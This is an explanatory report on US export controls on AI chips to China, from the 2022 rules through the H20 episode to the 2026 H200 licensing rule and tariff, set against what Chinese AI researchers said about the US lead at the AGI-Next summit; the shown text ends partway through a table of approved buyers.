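# Chip export controls, the Nvidia H200 approval and China's chipmaking limits: what lay behind the pessimism at AGI-Next

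## Chips, computing power and US export controls before December 2025

Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held AGI-Next, a summit on advanced artificial intelligence, in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Researchers from Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent said at the summit that China was unlikely to catch up with the United States, and cited US export controls on chips as one reason, as Semafor reported in *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Their remarks raised the question of how much of China's lag would remain if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

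### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a computer multiplies these by other numbers that represent the user's text or images. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a processor that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for this kind of work. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. "Compute" means the total computing power available to a developer, which depends on the number and speed of its chips.

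Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they run data through a model and repeatedly adjust its parameters, often on thousands of chips for weeks. In inference, the finished model answers its users. A single answer takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of customers. The same hardware can do both jobs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told investors on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that its chips suit every phase from early training to inference. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers. Alibaba's Qwen team seems to face this problem daily, judging by a remark from its technical lead, Lin Junyang, in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated transcript of the summit.

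A chip's usefulness depends on the speed of its memory as well as its arithmetic, because the parameters sit in memory and the processor cannot multiply numbers that have not yet reached it. Memory speed matters most in inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest case the chip has to read every parameter again for each token. Suppose the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can read all the parameters at most 40 times a second, so one user gets at most 40 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise that limit. Developers ease the limit by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but they still want the fastest memory they can get. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside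 the processor, is designed to provide that speed.

The links between chips matter too. Large models do not fit on one chip, and training spreads the work over many chips that must constantly exchange results. A chip can calculate fast but have slow links, or the reverse, and Nvidia has taken advantage of this in designing its products for China.

### Who makes the chips, and who makes the machines

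Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung as its foundries, the factories that produce chips to a customer's design. The memory comes from Samsung, South Korea's SK Hynix and the American firm Micron. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished products. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and the largest foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

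Foundries in turn depend on a small group of toolmakers, whose machines lay down thin films of material, etch them, inspect the result, and print circuit patterns on silicon with light (lithography). The five biggest are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese firms legally bought $38 billion of equipment from these five in 2024, according to *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear*. That was 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39% of the five companies' combined sales. The purchases show that the controls on machinery left a great deal of trade open, but the total includes machines for many kinds of semiconductor, so it is a poor measure of how many advanced AI chips China can make.

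Much of this work is done in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but the US government can restrict it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US licence requirements to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the government widened it to cover any firm using such technology to make chips for Huawei, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Advanced foundries generally rely on some American equipment, so the rule reaches factories outside the United States.

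### Licences, the Entity List and two kinds of control

An export licence is a government document that permits a specific export. Most American exports don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Controls*, but the exporter has to find out whether a given sale does. That depends on the item's technical features, its destination, who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, usually decides on licences for goods with both civilian and military uses.

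Where a sale does need a licence, BIS follows one of several review policies. Under a presumption of denial it normally refuses, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits. BIS stated in 2023 that it can still approve individual applications under a presumption of denial, so the two policies differ less than their names suggest. Decisions therefore depend heavily on the discretion of whoever is in office.

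Some licence requirements apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the list in 1997 because it feared that buyers might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It later widened the grounds for listing to include anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides whom to list. The most common licensing policy for listed organisations is a presumption of denial, according to the BIS *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025).

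Listing companies by name leaves gaps. Under the same guidance, a listing does not automatically cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries or sister companies. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, which Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. As of September 2025, BIS had also not listed ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's effort to make its own high-bandwidth memory.

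Controls on chips take effect sooner than controls on chipmaking tools. A ban on chips immediately limits what Chinese AI companies can buy, though they can keep using the chips they already own and can stockpile more if they see the ban coming. A ban on tools limits what Chinese factories can produce in later years, including chips that nobody has designed yet. Each ban is weaker without the other. If Washington banned only chips, Chinese foundries would gain a protected home market and could buy the machines to supply it. Chinese AI developers could keep buying from Nvidia if it banned only tools. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds a further aim, which is to withhold Western components so that Chinese firms cannot build their own advanced chipmaking machines.

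### The controls of 2022 to 2024 and Nvidia's responses

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to China. General rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which restricted both advanced chips and the machinery for making them. The rules also required Americans to have a licence to support advanced production at certain Chinese plants. Licence applications for equipment going to advanced plants faced a presumption of denial if the plant was Chinese-owned and a case-by-case review if a multinational owned it. The stated concern was that China would use the technology to build better weapons, make military decisions faster and monitor its own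 citizens. The US government later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to its own.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if both its arithmetic and its links to other chips were fast. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed but slowed the links. The A800, its substitute for the A100, exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800 was a similar adaptation of the H100. Chinese developers could do serious work with these chips, including DeepSeek, which used the H800 for its language model.

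The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. Its new rule, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing limit on overall performance or a limit on performance density, which is roughly a chip's performance relative to its area. Without the second limit, a seller could have offered many small chips, each slow enough to be legal, for the buyer to combine into the equivalent of a banned one. A business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also now needed a licence for these chips wherever in the world it took delivery. BIS only asked for comments about renting time on chips that somebody else owned.

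Nvidia responded within weeks with three more chips. The H20, which became the most important of them, belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H100 and H200. Hopper was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. The H20 has fewer working cores than the H100, which keeps its computing performance under the limits, but it still has fast high-bandwidth memory. Because the rules did not limit memory speed, Nvidia could sell a chip that was weak for training but well suited to inference.

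In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of manufacturing equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the purpose was to further weaken China's ability to make advanced chips. The memory controls hurt Chinese designers such as Huawei, which need high-bandwidth memory for their own products, but the H20, which already contained its memory, stayed on sale.

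A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced chips through third countries and cloud services. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now also needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that officials were worried buyers could use the H20's fast connections to build supercomputers. The requirement also applied to the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took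 effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and wrote off $4.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

The administration reversed course in the summer. The first new licences came in July according to Fortune (2025), or in August according to Nvidia's filings. In return, officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Nvidia warned its shareholders that any demand for a share of revenue could lead to lawsuits.

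The reversal also reopened the argument over what the controls were for. Supporters said sales would help American companies compete and might keep Chinese customers dependent on them. Opponents said the H20 would fill a gap that China could not yet fill itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials also objected that the government, after refusing for years to let Beijing bargain over national security decisions, was now trading them for money and trade concessions.

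Washington's approval of the H20 settled little, because Beijing did not want the chip, or at least acted that way. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia attributed the suspicion to bills in the US Congress that would require tracking features in chips, and denied that the H20 had any built-in vulnerability. In August Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. China's antitrust regulator also published a preliminary finding against Nvidia that month. According to Nvidia, the regulator held that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them products weakened to comply with US law, which broke the terms on which China had approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox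 in 2020.

Beijing had at least two possible motives for this behaviour. It may have wanted to reserve the market for domestic suppliers, and Nvidia says the government was encouraging customers to buy from Chinese competitors. It may also have been bargaining. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing could use the security complaints to press for better chips than the H20, and noted reports that it was pressing Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Either motive would lead officials to discourage purchases of the H20, so the events of that autumn are consistent with both.

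In the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter to April. Some of the spring buying may have been stockpiling, which would exaggerate the fall, but the market had plainly collapsed. Kress told investors on 19 November that large orders had never arrived, and she blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition inside China. Nvidia assumed no revenue from selling data-centre chips to China in its forecast for the next quarter. In its quarterly filing, the company said it was "effectively foreclosed" from that market and could not offer a competitive product that both governments would accept. In December, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

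## What the speakers at AGI-Next said

AGI-Next took place on a Saturday, and most of it was technical. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, convened the event and gave a keynote. Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin) of Alibaba's Qwen team also gave keynotes. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently moved to Tencent and appeared by video.

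Three English versions of the discussion exist. ChinaTalk translated about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript posted by Cyber Zen Heart, a technology influencer account. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) carries a longer text in rough English, compiled by the Chinese outlet Quantum Bit. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) is a looser translation of the panel alone. The wording varies and each version omits things that another includes, but they agree on the substance of the answers about China's prospects.

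Those answers were to the panel's last question. The moderator, Li Guangmi, had already asked how AI companies were specialising, what might replace current training methods, and how far AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) would get in 2026. He then asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what that would require. He was asking about first place, and a Chinese company could close most of the gap and still come second.

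### The four answers

Yao answered first and was the most hopeful. He called the probability "actually quite high" because Chinese companies quickly reproduce what others have shown to be possible and often improve on it. He gave electric vehicles and manufacturing as precedents.

Yao then said that China would need a breakthrough in lithography machines if compute turned out to be the bottleneck. He thought the country already had strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure, and that the main obstacles were production capacity and the software ecosystem, presumably meaning the tools programmers need to get good performance out of a chip. He also wanted a stronger market for business software. But he considered attitudes more important than chips or the business software market, and said China had too few people willing to bet on an unproven idea.

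Yao's optimism is slightly at odds with an answer he gave earlier. Li had asked which single company was most likely to lead if a new approach to AI emerged in 2027, and Yao had said "Probably still OpenAI." The two answers cover different periods, and they are also compatible if a company can take the lead without having invented the method, which is roughly what Yao thinks happened with electric cars.

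Lin called it "a dangerous question" and joked that speakers at such an event were not supposed to pour cold water on everything. He began by saying that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as "ours," in ChinaTalk's translation. He gave no source for the estimate. "Ours" could mean either China's compute or Alibaba's, though China's seems likelier because he was comparing the two countries.

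Lin then said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while in his own case "delivery" already took up the vast majority. He seems to have meant work for existing customers. In his keynote he had described how closely the Qwen team works with Alibaba Cloud, whose varied customers also need things like safety filters and text search tools. If customers come first, a chip shortage mostly cuts into research. For example, if one company has 100 units of compute and needs 80 for its customers, while a rival has 1,000 and needs 500, the rival has ten times as much compute in total but 25 times as much left for research.

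Li pressed Lin for a number, and Lin said 20%. He added that this was "already very optimistic" because of the many historical factors. In the Geopolitechs version, Li then asked whether the widening compute gap frightened him. Lin replied that nobody in the field could allow themselves to be afraid, and that he could accept not having the best model in the world as long as his models were useful to society.

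Yang Qiang gave no figure but said that the internet had also begun in the United States and that China had caught up quickly, producing world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected AI to follow a similar course, with consumer products flourishing first and business products soon after.

Tang did not give a figure either. He acknowledged a gap in research, especially between corporate laboratories, but thought conditions in China were improving. He had three reasons for hope: a younger generation willing to take risks, a business environment that the government could improve further, and the chance that Chinese researchers would persist longer than others.

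Tang made his gloomier and more widely quoted remark in his keynote. Chinese companies had done very well in 2025 with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tang noted that Chinese models held almost all of the top five places for open models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Some people had concluded from this that China had overtaken the United States, and he told them that "our gap might still be widening". In ChinaTalk's translation, his reason was that most large American models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them but not download them. A ranking of open models therefore leaves out the strongest American competition. That is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it does not show that the gap is growing, and Tang gave no measurement of it. In Wallstreetcn's version, he is just as tentative, saying that the gap may not be narrowing and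 could even be widening.

### Risk, research culture and paying customers

Much of the discussion of China's weaknesses had nothing to do with chips. Yao said Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, is technically very hard, but everyone knows it works, so a good Chinese team can expect to master it within months. Nobody knows how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its release), or whether it can be done, and Yao found it hard to get people to work on such problems.

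He also thought that Chinese laboratories cared too much about leaderboard rankings. The exception was DeepSeek, which he said worried less about scores and more about the right thing to do and how a model felt in real use. His other example was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In his view, it did not always top the programming rankings but was widely known as one of the most usable models.

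Yao did not treat any of this as a fixed national trait. He said that American laboratories may differ more from one another than they do from Chinese ones. By his account, OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so some of the difference might come only from the later start.

Lin made a similar point about investors. He said wealthy Americans backed early electric cars in the United States despite leaking roofs and some fatal accidents, and he did not believe wealthy people in China would have done the same. Both he and Tang saw more boldness among younger colleagues. Tang hoped the government could help free people like Lin from delivery work so that they would have time for original research.

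Yao said that selling AI to businesses was very hard in China compared with the United States, and that many teams went abroad to find customers. Many Americans, he said, will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly worse one costs $50 or $20. To explain why, he imagined an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. A strong model gets eight or nine of them right and a weaker one gets five or six, but the employee doesn't know which ones are wrong and so has to check the weaker model's work much more carefully. Lin had noticed on a recent trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that programming accounted for a great deal of AI use in the United States, while demand for AI programming in China was still much smaller.

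Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, was blunter. In *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, she told Liu that neither consumers nor companies in China pay for software. That is surely an exaggeration, but it fits what Yao and Lin described.

These causes are hard to separate from the shortage of compute. A company whose customers pay little has less money for chips, whatever the law allows it to buy. A laboratory with few spare chips has good reason to prefer safe projects, because a failed experiment uses up a larger share of its compute. Some of the caution that Yao attributed to culture may therefore be a sensible response to scarcity. Caution could also limit the effect of having more chips, since cautious companies might not use them for risky research. The speakers did not try to estimate how much each cause contributed.

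### Lin's case for scarcity

Lin also thought that having fewer chips had some benefits. He asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and said that the rich sometimes waste GPUs on training runs that turn out to be useless. Poor laboratories have to design their algorithms and computing infrastructure to suit each other, which rich ones have little incentive to do.

Yang Zhilin's keynote had included some savings of this sort. Moonshot had adopted a training method called Muon, which he said reached the same accuracy in predicting text with half as much data. For a model of a given size, that roughly halves the computation. A new design, Kimi Linear, ran six to ten times faster on very long inputs. But his main argument for Muon was a shortage of good training data, which American developers face too. His results show that Chinese laboratories can find large efficiencies,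 but they are weak evidence that a lack of chips drives them to look.

Tang went further, suggesting that efficiency might decide the next stage of competition. Developers could keep increasing their training data, from 10 terabytes to 30 and then to 100, but they might eventually spend one or two billion for very little improvement. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in a model's ability for each unit of investment. If returns do fall, the extra American compute is a smaller advantage than its quantity suggests. Tang did not seem to be relying on falling returns, since he also said that Zhipu would probably keep scaling up in 2026.

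Lin's larger hope was to design the next model and the next chip together. A chip built around a known model can devote its circuits and memory to the operations that model uses most, which might partly make up for an older manufacturing process. But a new chip took three years to produce, so in 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked Lin whether large models would still be Transformers (the network design behind most language models) three years later, and whether they would still be multimodal, handling images or sound as well as text. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be working at Alibaba by then. The answer to both questions turned out to be yes, and he told the audience that he deeply regretted not having pushed the project harder.

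He wondered whether such an opportunity might come again. But he gave his 20% figure after making this argument, so he evidently did not expect the benefits of scarcity to outweigh its drawbacks.

### How the press reported the summit

Several reports put Lin's figure below 20%, but all three English versions of the discussion have him say 20% or about 20%. Liu quoted him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* put the odds at less than 20%. 3DTested's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance* credited Bloomberg for the same wording, so the reports may not be independent. Wallstreetcn published both versions, with "within 20%" in its summary and "about 20%" in the text. Lin may have spoken more loosely than the transcripts suggest. The difference matters little, because he called 20% very optimistic and so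 probably didn't believe the true figure was higher.

More seriously, some reports changed what the figure measured. Wallstreetcn's summary presented it as the chance that China would lead the next paradigm (the next basic approach to building AI) and attributed it to several leading figures. Only Lin gave a number, and he was answering a question about the leading company. Semafor wrote that China had "only a slim chance of catching up", which is a different and gloomier claim than a one-in-five chance of coming first. It also listed Tencent among the companies giving this warning, although Yao, Tencent's representative on the panel, had called the chance of a Chinese lead quite high.

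Other coverage was more balanced. Liu reported both Yao's confidence and his view that a shortage of risk-takers was the bigger problem. The Decoder also noted that Yao was more optimistic, but reported that he had named three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up, although that period came from Li's question. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) led with the shift from chatbots to agents and mentioned the American lead second, which is closer to how the speakers had divided their time.

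GDN Online gave more space to the hopeful remarks, including Tang's praise for young entrepreneurs and Lin's belief that limited resources encourage innovation. It quoted Lin as saying that his side was "relatively strapped for cash", where ChinaTalk has "relatively constrained" and Liu has "relatively stretched thin". Lin went on to talk about computing capacity, so he probably didn't mean money. GDN Online also said that scarcity had already led to the joint design of algorithms and hardware. In the transcripts, Lin says that algorithms and infrastructure need to be tuned together now, and that models and chips could be designed together in the future.

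The reports also differ from the transcripts on export controls. Semafor and The Decoder both wrote that the speakers cited American chip controls as an obstacle. In the three English versions, no speaker mentions export controls, Nvidia or the H200 in the keynotes or on the panel. Yao's remark about lithography came closest. Many in the audience would have known that foreign restrictions keep the most advanced machines out of China, but Yao spoke only of whether China could achieve a breakthrough of its own. A speaker may have mentioned the controls in a passage that the editors cut, or to a reporter outside the hall, but neither outlet quoted anyone doing so.

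Liu handled this more carefully. He quoted Lin on the shortage of compute, then explained in his own words that Washington had barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips and the equipment to make comparable ones. On the effect on domestic supply, he quoted Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, who said of Chinese developers buying chips at home that "they can't get the volume". The link between Lin's complaint and American policy is reasonable, but Liu and Triolo made it, not Lin.

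## How the United States came to license H200 sales

American policy on chip sales to China was changing when the researchers met in Beijing. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but his announcement did not change the export regulations, and BIS still reviewed license applications for the chip with a presumption of denial. BIS issued a rule to change that on 13 January 2026, three days after the summit.

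### Trump's announcement

Trump announced on Truth Social that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, but not its Blackwell or Rubin chips (Fortune, 2025). The H200 was one generation behind the chips American companies were buying, but far faster than the H20. Huang had lobbied hard for the decision, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

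In return, the US government would receive 25% of the sales, compared with the 15% it had expected from the H20. Trump's post gave the figure as "$25%", and a White House official confirmed that he meant a percentage, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "responded positively" and that AMD and Intel would get the same treatment. He did not say how many H200s Nvidia could sell, and the Commerce Department was still working out the details.

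### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the export regulations' measure of how fast a chip does arithmetic:

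TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers usually count that as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second on a manufacturer's data sheet by the bit length therefore usually gives the same result as the formula.

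The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, and many chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, so the chip gets about the same score either way. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

Advertised speeds need one correction. Nvidia's headline figures often assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero, and this doubles the apparent speed. The regulations use the speed without sparsity. For the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. The TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The same calculation, using the manufacturers' published specifications, gives these results for four chips:

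| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The B200 is well over both limits, so a slightly slower version would not qualify either.

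BIS almost certainly chose the TPP limit with AMD's MI325X in mind. That chip is only 81 points, or 0.4%, below the limit, while the H200 is about 25% below. The memory bandwidth limit is looser, at 500 gigabytes a second above the MI325X's bandwidth. The rule names both chips as examples, which fits Trump's promise to treat AMD like Nvidia. It doesn't limit the speed of links between chips or the amount of memory, although applicants have to disclose both.

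A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, interprets this condition as excluding chips designed solely for export. The H20 is one of these, so it seems to fail the condition despite its low speed. Nvidia obtained its H20 licences in 2025 under a separate requirement, so the condition may not have affected them. But it does discourage Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the new limits, as the company did after the 2022 and 2023 rules.

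### From application to shipment

An exporter applies through BIS's online licensing system. To get case-by-case review, it must attach certifications and supporting data, or commit to sending them before it exports anything. Otherwise, BIS applies the presumption of denial. The application must state the chip's specifications, explain any changes since launch, and say how many units the exporter has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States.

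The exporter then has to show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer. This covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so a shortage of Blackwell chips in the United States could count against a sale of H200s to China.

The exporter must also certify that making the chips will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a version of the process it uses for the H200, so, read strictly, this condition would require Nvidia to show that TSMC had spare capacity or that the H200s already existed. John Molenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department on 14 January that a global memory shortage might also make the conditions hard to meet, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several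 Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026).

The rule also caps exports to China and Macau at 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China. BIS measures the cap in total TPP, which for identical chips is the same as counting units. American shipments count from the product's launch until the date of the application, so Nvidia's earlier American sales of the H200 still count after most of those customers have moved on to Blackwell.

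Lawyers have described the cap in different ways. The law firm Covington (2026) refers to chips exported "under the license", which could mean that each licence has its own 50% limit. The rule refers to the aggregate amount exported to China or Macau, which suggests that all shipments of a product count together. A separate limit for each licence would also achieve little, because an exporter could avoid it by applying twice.

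Several more conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. The recipient must check its own customers' identities, keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, and describe its physical security. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certifications, but much of the information in them comes from the Chinese buyer. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a buyer's written assurance does not protect them if other evidence suggests it is false.

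When the chips are going to a cloud provider, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and of users elsewhere whose parent companies are there. For a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba, this could mean naming almost every customer that will rent the chips. BIS had long held that renting computing power over a network is not by itself an export. Morgan Lewis called the disclosure requirement a significant departure from that policy and suggested that BIS might be about to reconsider the policy. BIS restricted remote access through a separate rule in November 2026.

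A less prominent clause could affect open models. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that the recipient will not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the clause would stop it from publishing a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s. The rule does not mention open models, and BIS may not have intended this.

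BIS and other agencies then decide whether to grant the licence. They can still refuse an exporter that has met every condition.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. It can test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must also be headquartered there, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the tests verify "performance and security". But the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities, such as speed and memory, so it is unclear what the security testing covers. The exporter can ship the chips once it has sent the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

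This route is open only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and other shipments from abroad, so a distributor that holds H200s in Taiwan cannot send them straight to Shenzhen under the new policy. BIS also kept the presumption for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, whose application BIS would still normally refuse. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore. This restriction may have helped to prevent Chinese companies from using overseas subsidiaries to get around the conditions, though it looks odd if the aim is to keep the chips away from the Chinese state.

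### How the government collects its 25%

Contractors outside the United States make most of these chips, so an exporter has to import them for testing before it can export them to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such imports, effective the next day. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance ranges. According to Pillsbury, one range covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The other covers chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, which includes the MI325X. The government evidently had these two products in mind, though a chip between the two ranges could qualify for case-by-case review without being subject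 to the tariff.

Importers do not pay the tariff if the chips are for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies or several other domestic uses. Pillsbury concluded that in practice the tariff seems to fall on chips intended for China. The United States often refunds duties on goods that the importer later exports, which is called duty drawback. Trump's proclamation rules that out for these chips, since otherwise the government would have to refund the tariff as soon as the chips left for China.

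A tariff on the import value need not produce exactly the 25% of sales that Trump announced. If Nvidia imports an H200 with a declared value of $20,000, it pays $5,000 at the border, has the chip tested and sends it to China. If the Chinese customer pays $25,000, the government has received 20% of the sale price. Pillsbury also pointed to a temporary import bond as a possible way around the tariff. Such bonds allow goods to enter duty-free for testing if they leave within a set period. If customs officials accepted them for the H200, the government might collect nothing.

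Sending the chips through American territory was a response to the legal problem with the H20 arrangement. A direct 25% payment in return for a licence would have faced the same bans on export taxes and licence fees. Quartz gave the ban on export fees as the reason for the route.

The tariff may not fully solve the problem. An opponent could argue that a duty with exemptions for nearly every domestic use is in effect an export tax. The government could answer that the importer owes the duty when the chips arrive, even if it never exports them. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs, but they have little reason to challenge an arrangement that lets them sell to China at all.

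### What BIS approved

By May 2026 the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Quartz. BIS had also authorised the computer maker Lenovo and the manufacturer Foxconn to act as distributors, and Lenovo confirmed its approval. The licences limited each approved company to 75,000 chips.

Much more detail came out on 19 November. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a provision of the export control law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals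 for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed the following buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
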